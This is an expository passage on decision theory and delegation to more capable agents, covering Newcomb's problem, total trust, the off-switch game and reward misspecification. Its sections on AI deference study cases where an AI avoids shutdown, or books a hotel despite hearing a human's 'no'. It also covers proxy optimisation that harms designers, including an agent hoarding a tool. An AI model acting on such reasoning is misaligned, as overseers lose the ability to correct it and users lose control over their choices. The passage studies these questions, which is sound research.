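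The weaker player can also exploit the stronger one's ability to adapt. In *Bounded Versus Unbounded Rationality*, Gilboa and Samet consider a repeated game between a player who must use a finite machine and one with no limits. They assume that the machine can get from any state to any other, which excludes machines that punish a single act forever. The unlimited player then has a dominant strategy, one that is best against every such machine. The weaker player knows that her opponent will find the best reply to whatever machine she picks, so she can pick one whose best reply suits her, a tactic Gilboa and Samet call blackmail.

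A machine with three states is enough to do this in the prisoner's dilemma. It starts in state 1:

| State | The machine's act | Next state if the opponent cooperates | Next state if the opponent defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defect | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | Cooperate | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | Defect | 1 | 3 |

If the stronger player always cooperates, he gets 0 and 3 in alternate rounds, an average of 1.5. If he always defects, he gets 1. If he defects only when the machine cooperates, he gets 0, 4 and 0 in turn, an average of about 1.33. He therefore does best by cooperating every time, which gives the weaker player 4 and 3 in alternate rounds, an average of 3.5. The stronger player would do better if he could convince her beforehand that he will never accept less than an equal share, but he can't make that threat credible if he is known to always choose the best reply.

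The stronger player also needs time to learn his opponent's strategy. Fortnow and Whang describe machines that defect until the other player enters a secret sequence of moves. A machine with 21 states can require a sequence of 20 moves, and whatever strategy the stronger player uses, at least one of these machines will keep defecting for about a million rounds. So even an unlimited player may gain little from being able to learn if the game is short or he cares mostly about the near future.

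Gilboa and Samet show that in a repeated zero-sum game, the unlimited player can hold the machine's long-run payoff down to what the machine could guarantee without randomizing. In matching pennies, the machine then loses nearly every round. Fortnow and Whang explain why blackmail doesn't work in matching pennies. The unlimited player can predict the machine's next coin and wins 1 whether it shows heads or tails, so the machine can't reward or punish him. Fortnow and Whang also show that he can learn to win in a number of rounds that grows only polynomially with the size of the machine.

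This doesn't contradict Ben-Porath's result, because the unlimited player in Gilboa and Samet's model can always use the enormous strategy that Ben-Porath's larger machine may be too small to carry out. A weaker player is also much harder to beat if its machine makes random choices during the game instead of following a fixed sequence, because its opponent can't predict those choices.

### Predictors and Newcomb's problem

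An agent may also face someone who responds to what she would do, before she does it. The physicist William Newcomb devised the best-known case, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. There is $1,000 in an open box, and a closed box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the closed box or take both. A predictor has already put the million in the closed box if he predicted that she would take only that one, and left it empty if he predicted that she would take both. Suppose he is right 99% of the time about each kind of person, and that utility equals money. The averages are

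$$\begin{aligned}\text{one box:}\quad &0.99\times1{,}000{,}000=990{,}000,\\ \text{both boxes:}\quad &0.01\times1{,}000{,}000+1{,}000=11{,}000.\end{aligned}$$

People who take one box do better on average if the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%.

The argument for taking one box is that people who do so end up rich. David Lewis named this argument in the title of a 1981 paper, *"Why Ain'cha Rich?"*, after the question one-boxers ask. If taking both boxes is rational, it seems odd that rational people know beforehand that they can expect to leave with so much less.

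Causal decision theorists, who evaluate acts by what they cause, reply that the two groups faced different opportunities. Imagine 1,000 people of each kind:

| | Closed box contains the million | Closed box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Takes one box | 990 people, who get 1,000,000 each | 10 people, who get 0 each |
| Takes both boxes | 10 people, who get 1,001,000 each | 990 people, who get 1,000 each |

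In either column, those who took both boxes got $1,000 more. The one-boxers are richer because almost all of them had a million dollars in front of them, and their choice didn't put it there. Lewis, who would have taken both boxes, said that people like him never had the chance to choose the million. Allan Gibbard and William Harper had argued similarly in 1978 that if someone rewards people he predicts will be irrational, irrational people will be rich, but this doesn't make them rational.

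The reply is correct about what the act causes, and the one-boxers' average is also correct. If the evaluator compares expected utility before the prediction, the agent who will take one box has 990,000 and the one who will take both has 11,000. If the evaluator treats the contents of the box as fixed, taking both is worth $1,000 more. An evaluator who claims that one of the two agents achieves higher expected utility must therefore specify whether the comparison is made before or after the prediction.

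The two sides agree about commitment. Suppose an agent can lock the open box before the predictor makes his prediction, so that she can't take the $1,000. A causal decision theorist would lock it, because the lock causes the predictor to put the million in the closed box. She would pay almost as much for the lock as the million is worth to her, even though all it does to her options is remove one worth $1,000. After the prediction, she would pay nothing for it.

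### Choosing the whole policy in advance

Some philosophers and AI researchers propose that an agent should choose a whole policy and keep to it even when nothing forces her to. The philosopher Edward McClennen defended a version called resolute choice, and the programmer Wei Dai proposed another, updateless decision theory, in 2009. In Dai's version, the agent follows the policy that would have had the highest expected utility before she made any observations, taking into account how others respond to the policy. In Newcomb's problem, this policy is to take one box.

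The proposal restores the theorem for nested options under a strong condition. Suppose others respond only to the policy $\pi$ that the agent will actually follow, and not to the policies she could have followed. Her value is then

$$V(\Pi)=\max_{\pi\in\Pi}U(\pi,r(\pi)).$$

If her policy set grows, her old best policy still gets the same response and has the same expected utility, so her value can't fall. A seller who is known to keep his word could inspect the car and still sell it for 50, whatever he found. The defender could leave the bridge standing, because the attacker would know the defender would fight. In Osborne's game, the informed player could play safe and get 2.

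But the agent must keep to the policy even when breaking it would give a better result. The seller has to give up a good car, worth 80 to him, for 50. If the attacker makes a mistake and advances, the defender has to fight and get 1 when he could retreat and get 4. Critics of the proposal ask why an agent should accept such a loss when the benefit is already secure or already lost. The question is hardest to answer in a version of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are open. An agent who sees the million can take both it and the $1,000. She must leave the $1,000 to follow the policy that was best in advance, although nothing she does now can make the million disappear.

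A defender of the proposal can answer that only agents who would leave the $1,000 usually see the million. Causal decision theorists agree that this is a good reason to want to be such an agent before the prediction, but they deny that it gives the agent a reason to leave the money afterwards. This disagreement is about what it is rational to do and doesn't affect the averages.

Choosing policies in advance also doesn't protect an agent from someone who responds to how she reasons instead of what she will do. A predictor could put the million only in front of people who follow causal decision theory. Everyone else would then be poorer whatever they chose, and the argument from wealth would favor two-boxing. The one-boxers' wealth is therefore evidence about how agents do with one kind of predictor, and we would need to know how common such predictors are to say which way of deciding does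 best overall.

### Who knows, who can commit, and whose interests are opposed

To apply these results to a particular agent, we should first ask who knows about the new ability or will find out before acting. If nobody does, others behave as before and the earlier theorems apply. The ability can still help if there is some chance of discovery. If an unsuspecting buyer has probability $d$ of learning about the inspection before she makes an offer, the seller expects $65-20d$, so inspecting pays as long as $d$ is below 3/4. But a dealer who sells many cars can't rely on secrecy for long, because his customers will notice that all the cars he sells are bad. Others' beliefs also matter more than the truth, since an agent can suffer from a reputation for abilities she doesn't have.

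If others do know, it matters whether the agent can commit herself before they respond. A promise isn't enough if everyone can see that she would gain by breaking it. She may be able to sign a contract, as the owners of the orchards could before the forecast, or give up the option that worries the other side. A commitment that would have earned a million if made before the prediction is worth nothing after it. An agent who can't commit may do better to refuse the ability, provided that others can see her refusal.

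In a two-player game where one player's gain is always the other's loss, a known ability can't lower the agent's expected utility in equilibrium, although it may add very little. If the players share some interests, or if there are more than two of them, we have to work out how the others will respond. The seller's inspection would gain him 15 if the buyer's offer stayed the same, but her new offer costs him 20. We need estimates of both numbers to say whether he should inspect.

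## Decide whether to defer to the more capable agent

A farmer can let an adviser with a better forecast choose her crop. She then has to evaluate someone else's choice, and she does so with her own utility function and her own probabilities, including probabilities for what the adviser believes and wants. Let $E$ stand for her expectation, $u$ for her utility function and $S$ for whatever act the adviser will choose. She should delegate the choice if

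$$E[u(S)]\ \ge\ \max_a E[u(a)].$$

This condition doesn't include the adviser's own expectation. Even if he is certain that he would choose better than she would, she needs her own reasons to agree.

### Predict the result without predicting the moves

The farmer usually can't find those reasons by predicting what he will choose, because if she could predict it, she wouldn't need him. Arbital's online reference article *Vingean uncertainty* describes this situation. The name comes from the novelist Vernor Vinge, whose editor rejected a story about a superhuman mind because nobody could write it. Anyone who could predict every move of the chess computer Deep Blue could play as well as it did by copying its moves. Its programmers couldn't do this, but they knew it would try to win and could predict the result of a game better than the moves. As an agent gets stronger, an observer becomes more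 sure of the outcome of its actions even while becoming less sure which actions it will take.

Arbital contrasts Deep Blue with an imaginary player, RandomBlue, which picks each move at random according to the observer's probabilities for Deep Blue's move. The observer assigns the same probabilities to both players' next moves but expects very different results.

For example, suppose a player can make a normal move, which wins half the time, or sacrifice a piece. The observer thinks there is a 10% chance that the sacrifice is brilliant and wins 90% of the time. Otherwise it wins 10% of the time. A strong player can tell whether the sacrifice is brilliant and makes it only if it is. A random player sacrifices 10% of the time, whether or not it is brilliant.

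| | Strong player | Random player |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a sacrifice | 10% | 10% |
| Chance of winning, before the move | 54% | 47% |
| Chance of winning, after a sacrifice | 90% | 18% |

A surprising move is therefore evidence that a strong player will do well, but that a random player will do badly. This difference depends on the observer not being able to work out whether the sacrifice succeeds. In a game as simple as noughts and crosses, people already know the best moves, so a stronger player's moves won't surprise them.

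A reader of Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, a companion article, objected that a person could predict Deep Blue's moves by working through its program on paper. This is true in principle, but it would take far longer than the game. The limit on prediction applies to observers with limited time, which includes anyone deciding whether to trust such a program.

To be confident in the result, an observer must know what the agent is trying to achieve and have reason to think that it finds good ways to achieve it in this kind of problem. Deep Blue's programmers met both conditions because they knew how it chose its moves. Someone without that knowledge has to infer the agent's goal and ability from its record, as with the chess player who had won fifty games. Skill alone is not enough, because if a gambler has paid a strong chess player to lose, her skill makes it more likely that she will lose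 without anyone noticing.

### Total trust

The farmer may want to know when she should let an agent make any decision at all for her. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, answered this for an agent that has her utility function. Their condition is called total trust. Let $\hat E[X]$ be the agent's expectation of some quantity $X$, which the farmer may not know. She totally trusts the agent if, for every quantity $X$ and every number $t$,

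$$E\big[X \mid \hat E[X]\ge t\big]\ \ge\ t.$$

In words, if she learned only that the agent expects $X$ to be at least $t$, she would expect that too. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) states the theorem that she totally trusts the agent if and only if, in every decision, she finds delegating at least as good as choosing for herself.

We can see why from decisions with two options:

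1. Suppose total trust fails for some $X$ and $t$. Offer the agent a choice between $X$ and a certain $t$. It takes $X$ whenever it expects at least $t$ from it. By the farmer's probabilities, $X$ is worth less than $t$ on average in those cases, so she would do better to take the certain $t$ herself.
2. Suppose total trust holds, and the options are $a$ and $b$. Let $X=u(a)-u(b)$. The agent takes $a$ when $\hat E[X]\ge0$. In those cases, the farmer also expects $a$ to be at least as good as $b$, so delegating is at least as good as always taking $b$. Exchanging $a$ and $b$ shows that it is also at least as good as always taking $a$.

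An agent that starts with the farmer's prior, observes more than she does and conditionalizes meets the condition. After each observation $o$, its expectation $\hat E[X]$ equals $E[X\mid o]$, which is what she would expect if she had made the same observation. So $\hat E[X]\ge t$ exactly when the agent's observation would lead her to expect at least $t$. Her expectation given that $\hat E[X]\ge t$ is an average of numbers that are each at least $t$, so it is also at least $t$. If the adviser has the 80% accurate forecast, she expects 7.2 from delegating and 6 from choosing her own crop. This is Good's theorem applied to evidence that the adviser has and she doesn't. The argument fails if she thinks he updates badly or trusts an unreliable forecast.

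Total trust doesn't always require adopting the agent's probabilities. Dorst and colleagues wanted a condition that also covers modest experts, who aren't certain they deserve deference. *Local Trust*, an online post about their work, considers trust on a single topic. In its example, when a forecaster gives rain a 75% chance, we should believe 70%, but we would still rather let her decide than rely on our own opinion. This can happen if her more confident forecasts make up for the error. Suppose she says 75% and 90% equally often, and it rains on 70% of the days when she says 75% and 95% of the days when she says 90%. It then rains on 82.5% of the days when she says at least 75%, so she passes the test at that threshold.

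Combining her forecast with what we know about her errors is better still. If a ticket that pays 1 when it rains costs 0.72, she would buy it after either forecast, but we would refuse it when she says 75%, which saves an average of 0.02 each time.

### When the agent's values may differ

Total trust settles whether to defer only when the agent wants what the evaluator wants. Herrmann and colleagues drop this assumption and ask when a person, Alice, should delegate to an agent, Bob, whose beliefs and utility function she doesn't know for certain. In their framework, the answer depends on how accurate Bob's beliefs are, how well his values match hers, and his reach, which determines the decisions he will face.

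They first consider delegating every decision. They assume that Bob is certain of his own beliefs and utilities, that he might choose either option when he is indifferent, and that the possible decisions include acts whose results depend on any facts we like, including facts about Bob. Alice then finds delegation at least as good in every decision only if Bob shares every strict preference between acts that she would have if she learned exactly what he believes and wants.

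Their example of a bet on rain shows why the condition is so strict. Alice gives rain a probability of 1/2. Bob gives it 60% if it is going to rain and 40% if it isn't, so he always favors the correct outcome but is much too cautious. Suppose a ticket that pays 1 if it rains is priced at 0.5. Alice's expected gain from buying it herself is 0. If she lets Bob decide, he buys only when it will rain, which gains her 0.25 on average. At any other price, she does at least as well by delegating as by deciding herself.

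We can now add a ticket that costs 90 cents and pays a dollar if it rains, but is void and refunded unless Bob's probability of rain is 60%. Alice would buy it because rain is certain whenever the ticket isn't void, and her expected gain is 5 cents. Bob would refuse to pay 90 cents for what he considers a 60% chance of a dollar. We can construct a similar decision for any disagreement that would remain after Alice learned Bob's beliefs and values, so that the right choice depends only on that disagreement.

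The theorem is a good reason not to hand over all decisions to an agent whose values are merely similar to one's own. But few people delegate that much. Alice could let Bob handle every ordinary bet on rain and never lose by it. For a limited set of decisions, she has to compare how much she gains from his knowledge with how much she loses because his values differ from hers.

### A box with an unknown payoff

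Herrmann and colleagues illustrate the comparison with a box that contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability. Alice receives the contents if someone opens the box and 0 if it stays closed. On her own, she opens it because the contents are worth 2 on average.

Bob may look into another box first, which shows him one of the two values that are not in Alice's box. He then decides whether to open hers. But he may also have a bias that adds 4 to the value he puts on opening the box, or subtracts 3 from it. (The bias must apply only to opening. A constant added to the value of leaving the box closed as well wouldn't change his choice.)

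| Value Bob sees | Average of the remaining two | No bias | Bias of +4 | Bias of −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −1 | Leaves it closed | Opens | Leaves it closed |
| 3 | 1.5 | Opens | Opens | Leaves it closed |
| −5 | 5.5 | Opens | Opens | Opens |
| **Alice's expected payoff** | | 2.33 | 2.00 | 1.83 |

If Bob shares Alice's values, his information raises her expected payoff from 2.00 to 2.33. If he has one of the two biases, and each is equally likely, she gets 1.92 on average, so she should open the box herself. The bias lowers her expected payoff by 0.42, which is more than the 0.33 his information adds. But if there is more than a 20% chance that he has no bias, and the two biases are otherwise equally likely, she does better to delegate.

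Herrmann and colleagues reach the same conclusion with a score equal to the losses from wrong decisions minus the gains from correct ones, so a lower score is better. The gains in their table of cases add up to 43/12, but they print 32/12, and Herrmann, Chari and colleagues (2026) repeat the misprint in the conference version. Correcting it changes Bob's score from −0.92 to −1.83. Alice's score of −2 is still lower, so the conclusion holds.

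A similar error does change the verdict in another of their examples. The box contains −$400, $25, $100 or $225. The average is negative, so Alice would leave the box closed and get nothing. Bob again sees one value that isn't in the box. His utility is the square root of a gain, or minus the square root of a loss, so a loss of $400 counts as only −20. He opens the box if he sees −$400 or $25. His choices are worth $22.92 to Alice on average, but he charges a fixed fee of $50. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that she should pay it, but the score they print for Bob, −700/12, leaves out the fee. After paying the fee, she loses $27.08 on average. Even an adviser with the same information and her own values would be worth only $29.17 to her, which is less than the fee.

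### An agent that faces other decisions

Bob may also face decisions that Alice never would. To isolate this effect, Herrmann and colleagues give the two of them the same beliefs and the same values. Alice comes across one of three boxes, with equal probability, and Bob comes across one of five:

| Possible contents | Value to someone who decides well | Who may face it |
|---|---|---|
| −6, 3 or 9 | 2 | Both |
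| −8, −4 or 12 | 0 | Both |
| −10, 2 or 3 | 0, by leaving it closed | Both |
| 1, 2, 3 or 4 | 2.5 | Bob only |
| Always 5 | 5 | Bob only |

Alice expects a utility of 2/3, or about 0.67, and Bob expects 9.5/5, or 1.90. She would therefore give up as much as 1.23 in utility to have him act in her place, even though he knows nothing that she doesn't. If the worst result Bob could bring about is better for Alice than the best she could achieve herself, she should delegate to him even if he wants to harm her.

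Wider reach can also lower expected utility. It changes which decision comes up instead of adding options to the same decision, so the theorem for nested options doesn't apply. If the two additional boxes always contained losses, Bob would leave them closed, but his average would still fall to 0.40. An agent with values of its own might open them. Before she delegates, Alice needs to estimate which problems the agent will run into as well as how skilled it is at solving them.

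### An AI that can let a human decide

The roles are reversed when an AI system is skilled at acting but a human knows better what the human wants. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) modelled this case to find out when a robot would let a human switch it off. The robot is considering an act whose utility to the human is $U$. It aims to maximize the human's utility but is uncertain about $U$. It can act at once, switch itself off (utility 0), or propose the act and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

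A rational human allows the act exactly when $U$ isn't negative. Compared with the robot's best alternative, waiting then adds

$$\Delta=\min\big\{P(U>0)\,E[U\mid U>0],\ \ P(U<0)\,E[-U\mid U<0]\big\},$$

where the probabilities are the robot's. This can't be negative, and it is positive if the robot thinks the act might be good and might be bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare the result to the theorem on the value of information, because the human's decision tells the robot whether $U$ is positive.

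Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, works through a case devised by the AI researcher Stuart Russell. An AI assistant can book an expensive hotel for Alice or ask her first. It thinks that her utility from the booking is equally likely to lie anywhere in some range:

| Range of Alice's utility | Book at once | Ask first | Gain from asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 8 |
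| −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 0.5 |

In the second case, the assistant is 90% sure that she wants the hotel. It still gains by asking, but only a little, because there is a 10% chance that she will refuse, and a refusal saves only 5 on average.

The gain requires that the human's answer depend on $U$. If she pressed the switch at random, waiting would never be better than the better of the other two options. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that takes a toddler to preschool. The car knows what it should do and the toddler doesn't, so it would be irresponsible to offer the toddler an off switch.

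### A human who makes mistakes

Most people are somewhere between the rational human and the toddler. Let $\pi(U)$ be the probability that the human allows an act with utility $U$, and suppose the robot's beliefs about $U$ follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting then adds

$$\Delta=\sigma^2\,E[\pi'(U)]-|\mu|\,P(C),$$

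where $\pi'$ is the slope of $\pi$, and $C$ is the event that the human overrules what the robot would have done. The second term is what the robot would lose if she overruled it at random. The first is what it gains because she is more likely to allow better acts, and it grows with the robot's uncertainty.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, work out the result for a human who compares utilities with some random error. The table gives $\Delta$ for an act that the robot expects to be worth 1, when the human perceives its utility with a normally distributed error:

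| Robot's uncertainty (σ) | Human makes no errors | Standard deviation of error 1 | Standard deviation of error 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.16 | −0.37 |
| 1 | 0.08 | −0.02 | −0.26 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.04 |

The top row illustrates their main result, that a robot with no uncertainty about the human's utility never does best by deferring to a human who makes mistakes. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) had already stated this result. Uncertainty is necessary for deference but not sufficient, as the two negative entries in the second row show. If asking makes the human even slightly worse off, a robot without uncertainty won't defer even to a human who never errs.

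Benavoli and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations in which a robot learned a person's utility function from 30 noisy comparisons. A robot that kept only its best estimate, as a standard neural network would, never deferred. Robots that kept a range of possible utility functions sometimes deferred, even when that range was only roughly calculated.

These results are calculated from the robot's own beliefs, so they don't show whether the human benefits when it doesn't defer. She gains if the robot is confident because it has good evidence, but an overconfident robot ignores her correction exactly when she most needs to make one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the human gets the most value when the robot's uncertainty matches its evidence, and that excessive uncertainty makes the robot ineffective, so designers can't solve this problem by making it as uncertain as possible.

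As a robot learns more about the human's preferences, it usually becomes more certain of them, so it has less reason to defer.

### Why an AI might not defer

Neth argues that the result for a rational human also requires strong assumptions about the AI. The AI must maximize expected utility and be certain that it will conditionalize, since otherwise it may refuse free information. But designers might want an AI that gives extra weight to bad outcomes or uses a set of priors instead of a single one. Exact conditionalization is computationally intractable in general, and a sufficiently advanced AI would know that its own updating might fail.

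This shows that deference isn't guaranteed, but not that refusals would be common. In the hotel case, if the assistant has a probability $e$ of doing the opposite of what Alice tells it, asking is worth $18-26e$ in the first row of the hotel table and $40.5-41e$ in the second. The less certain assistant should still ask if $e$ is below about 31%, but the more certain one should ask only if $e$ is below about 1.2%. Neth's objection therefore applies most strongly to an assistant that is already confident.

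The same figures apply to his other objection, that an AI may update perfectly but mishear what the human wants. Suppose the confident assistant mishears 5% of answers. If it always does what it hears, it expects 38.45, which is less than the 40 it gets by booking at once. But Good's theorem still holds, so listening can't hurt an assistant that remains free to decide. When it hears "no", it calculates that there is a 32% chance that Alice said "yes" and that booking is worth about 11 on average, so it books the hotel anyway. An assistant can therefore value information about what a human wants and still disobey her, so valuing that information isn't enough to make an off switch work.

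An AI may also know something that the human doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that, in this case, even an AI assisting a perfectly rational human sometimes does best by avoiding shutdown. Suppose an action's value is the sum of two parts. The AI sees only the first, which is equally likely to be 3, 0 or −3, and the human sees only the second, which is equally likely to be 1 or −1. The best plan is for the AI to act at once if it sees 3, ask the human if it sees 0, and switch itself off if it sees −3, which gives the human an expected utility of about 1.17.

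If the robot also asked when it saw 3, a human who saw −1 couldn't tell whether the act was worth 2 or −1. Her best policy would be to allow it every time, and her expected utility would fall to 1. She is better off with a robot that sometimes acts without asking her, provided that it has her utility function. If she could tell the robot which value she saw, it could make the right choice in every case without leaving the final decision to her.

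## Check whether the designer gains when the agent does

The robot in the off-switch models tries to maximize the human's utility. Real designers can seldom write down everything they care about, so they build agents that optimize a simpler proxy for their utility, such as a test score or ratings from a program that imitates human raters. A more capable agent may score higher on the proxy without increasing the designer's utility.

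Suppose an agent raises its expected proxy value by 5. Its behaviour depends only on the proxy, not on what the designer wants. She gains 5 if her utility equals the proxy, loses 5 if her utility is the negative of the proxy, and gains nothing if she is indifferent among all the results. To tell whether she gains, we therefore also need to know how the proxy and her utility vary together. Alice faced a similar problem when she considered delegating to a biased adviser, but his ability was fixed. Here we want to know what happens as the agent gets better at optimizing.

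### The designer's gain as a covariance

Let $\tilde U(\pi)$ be the expected proxy value of policy $\pi$, and let $U(\pi)$ be its expected utility for the designer. We use the earlier formula for an agent with default $p_0$ and selection strength β, with the proxy in place of utility, so its probability $p_\beta(\pi)$ of following policy $\pi$ is proportional to $p_0(\pi)\,e^{\beta\tilde U(\pi)}$. As before, this probability changes with β at the rate $p_\beta(\pi)\big[\tilde U(\pi)-E_\beta[\tilde U]\big]$, where $E_\beta$ is the average under the agent's current probabilities. Multiplying by $U(\pi)$ and adding over all policies gives the rate at which the designer's expected utility changes:

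$$\frac{d}{d\beta}E_\beta[U]=E_\beta[\tilde U U]-E_\beta[\tilde U]\,E_\beta[U]=\mathrm{Cov}_\beta(\tilde U,U).$$

The designer gains from a small increase in β if policies with high proxy values also tend to have high true values, and loses if they tend to have low ones. The covariance between proxy and true values can be negative, so a higher β can lower her expected utility. If the proxy is her true utility, the covariance becomes a variance, which can't be negative. This gives the earlier result that a higher β never lowers the agent's own expected utility.

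*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* splits a proxy into two parts, which makes the condition easier to apply. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) deals with language models that developers train to produce answers with a high predicted approval from human raters. It writes the proxy as $\alpha q+(1-\alpha)s$, where $q$ is the answer's true acceptability and $s$ is some other feature that the raters happened to reward. The covariance is then

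$$\alpha\,\mathrm{Var}_\beta(q)+(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{Cov}_\beta(s,q).$$

Suppose $s$ is the answer's length. If length is unrelated to quality among the answers the model now gives, stronger selection still improves quality, though it also makes the answers longer. If the longest answers are mostly padding, the second term is negative and may outweigh the first.

### A rare option with a misleading score

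The covariance depends on β because the agent's probabilities do. A proxy can therefore be a good guide to the designer's utility at first and a bad one later. Suppose an agent has four options:

| Option | Default probability | Proxy value | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.199 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.001 | 6 | −10 |

The proxy is exactly right for the first three options and badly wrong for the fourth, which the agent almost never takes by default. As β rises, the results are:

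| β | Chance of option 4 | Expected proxy value | Designer's expected utility | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | 1.3% | 1.09 | 0.88 | −0.03 |
| 1 | 12.6% | 1.94 | −0.09 | −5.3 |
| 2 | 92.3% | 5.67 | −9.1 | −3.5 |

The expected proxy value rises all the way down the table. The designer's expected utility peaks when β is about 0.49. When β is above about 0.77, she would have done better with the default.

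A test of the default behaviour would probably miss the problem. The correlation between proxy and true value is 0.81 at β = 0. A designer who examines 100 choices made by the default agent has a 90% chance of never seeing option 4, in which case the proxy looks perfect. She would need about 3,000 choices for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, but only about 230 from an agent with β = 0.5, because stronger selection makes the option more common. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* also constructs a case in which optimizing a reward that looked predictive in training lowers the true acceptance rate.

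### When a wrong proxy does no harm

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that a proxy objective can be safe even if it omits part of the designer's utility. Whether an omission is dangerous depends on the task, the environment and the actions available to the agent.

For example, suppose option 4 had a true value of 3 instead of −10. Its proxy value of 6 would be twice its true value, but the proxy would rank all four options correctly, and every increase in β would help the designer. This holds for any proxy that ranks all the policies as she does. If we draw two policies independently from the agent's probabilities, the one with the higher proxy value is never worse for her, so the difference in proxy value times the difference in true value is never negative. The covariance is half the average of this product, so it is never negative either.

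A proxy can rank the outcomes correctly and still lead the agent to choose the wrong action. In the crop table, doubling the value of the best harvest keeps the harvests in order but puts crop A ahead of crop C, so an agent with that proxy would plant the wrong crop.

A bad result also doesn't prove that the proxy was wrong. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* recommends tracing a failure to the specified objective, what the agent learned, how it carried out the task, or a combination of these. We can often begin by comparing the true value with the proxy value. If the true value fell while the proxy value rose, the agent optimized the proxy successfully, and the proxy is the likely source of the harm. If both fell, something went wrong in the learning or the execution.

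### What designers leave out

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested the effect of wrong proxies directly. They constructed nine of them in four simulated environments, trained agents on each proxy and scored the agents by the true reward. They recorded whether the true reward dropped and whether the agents' behaviour changed suddenly as the models grew larger. Their proxies had three kinds of defect:

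- Misweighting: the proxy includes the right quantities but gives them the wrong importance. A traffic controller may care about both commuting time and hard acceleration, which increases carbon emissions, but put too little weight on acceleration.
- Wrong ontology: the proxy uses a different quantity to capture the same concept, such as average speed in place of commuting time.
- Wrong scope: the proxy measures the right quantity over too small a domain, such as traffic on the motorway but not on the side roads.

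The covariance formula shows when misweighting does harm. Let $T$ be commuting time and $A$ the amount of acceleration, and suppose the true utility is $-T-cA$ but the proxy is only $-T$. The designer's utility changes at the rate $\mathrm{Var}_\beta(T)+c\,\mathrm{Cov}_\beta(T,A)$. She gains if shorter commutes tend to come with gentler driving. If they tend to come with harder acceleration, the second term is negative, and she loses when it is larger in magnitude than the first.

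Pan and colleagues set out to build faulty proxies, so we can't use the share that did harm to estimate how often ordinary proxies do harm. But their method is right for this question, because it compares agents of different ability on an objective that none of them was trained to optimize.

A small error in a proxy can matter a lot over a long period. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) studies proxies that give some reward for reaching a goal that is useful only as a step towards another. Suppose an agent can use a tool to finish a job worth 10, but must then wait 200 days before starting another. Finishing jobs earns it about 0.05 a day. If the proxy also gives 0.1 a day for holding the tool, the agent earns more by holding it forever and never finishing a job. An agent that optimizes the average proxy reward less thoroughly might still finish some jobs.

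### A world with limited resources

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves that in some environments, every fixed proxy that leaves something out eventually does harm. In the paper's model, the world has several attributes, and a human wants more of each. Resources are limited, so an agent can't keep increasing one attribute without reducing another. The proxy includes only some of the attributes.

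In their example, a website recommends content, and its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The true utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The proxy is revenue plus engagement, which are easier to measure. Suppose these two start at 1 and the other two at 7, and the agent moves resources from the second pair to the first:

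| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy value | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.40 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.74 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the designers gain, because they have little revenue and engagement and plenty of the other attributes. After 5 they lose, and the final state is worse for them than the first. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found the same pattern whichever two attributes they put in the proxy.

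Their theorem gives conditions under which the loss has no limit. For any level of utility, the feasible states that reach it must lie within a bounded region, and some attribute missing from the proxy must be able to fall low enough. In the website example the loss is limited, because the sum of squares keeps every attribute between −10 and 10. A case with unlimited loss has two attributes, $x$ and $y$, whose sum can't exceed 0, and the utility function $2-e^{-x}-e^{-y}$. The less there is of an attribute, the more it hurts to lose another unit. If the proxy is $x$ alone, the agent keeps raising $x$ and lowering $y$. The human's utility is 0 when $x$ is 0, about −18 when $x$ is 3 and about −146 when $x$ is 5.

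This result is about a model, and it depends heavily on the second condition. If the missing attributes have a tolerable minimum, optimizing the proxy completely may do the human little harm, or even leave her better off than at the start.

### How much a safe objective has to specify

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much a designer would have to tell a very capable agent to make it safe. In their model, an environment gives the probability of each outcome under each policy. The designer has a true reward function $r$, which gives every outcome a value between −1 and 1. She knows $r$ but not which environment the agent will face, and she chooses a proxy $\hat r$ in advance. The agent then learns the environment completely and follows the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. Both reward functions depend only on outcomes,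 so the model excludes objectives that reward particular actions, such as imitating what a person would do.

They define a catastrophe by comparison with two baselines:

- The contemporary value, $V_0$, is the best expected true reward from a policy that contains no information about the environment or the designer's wishes. A humanoid robot with an untrained control program would fall over and lie there, so the world would stay much as it was.
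- The primordial value, $\bar V$, is the expected true reward when a fully informed agent optimizes a reward function that contains no information about the designer's wishes. If several such functions differ, we take the best one. A superintelligent robot would then rearrange the world in pursuit of an arbitrary goal.

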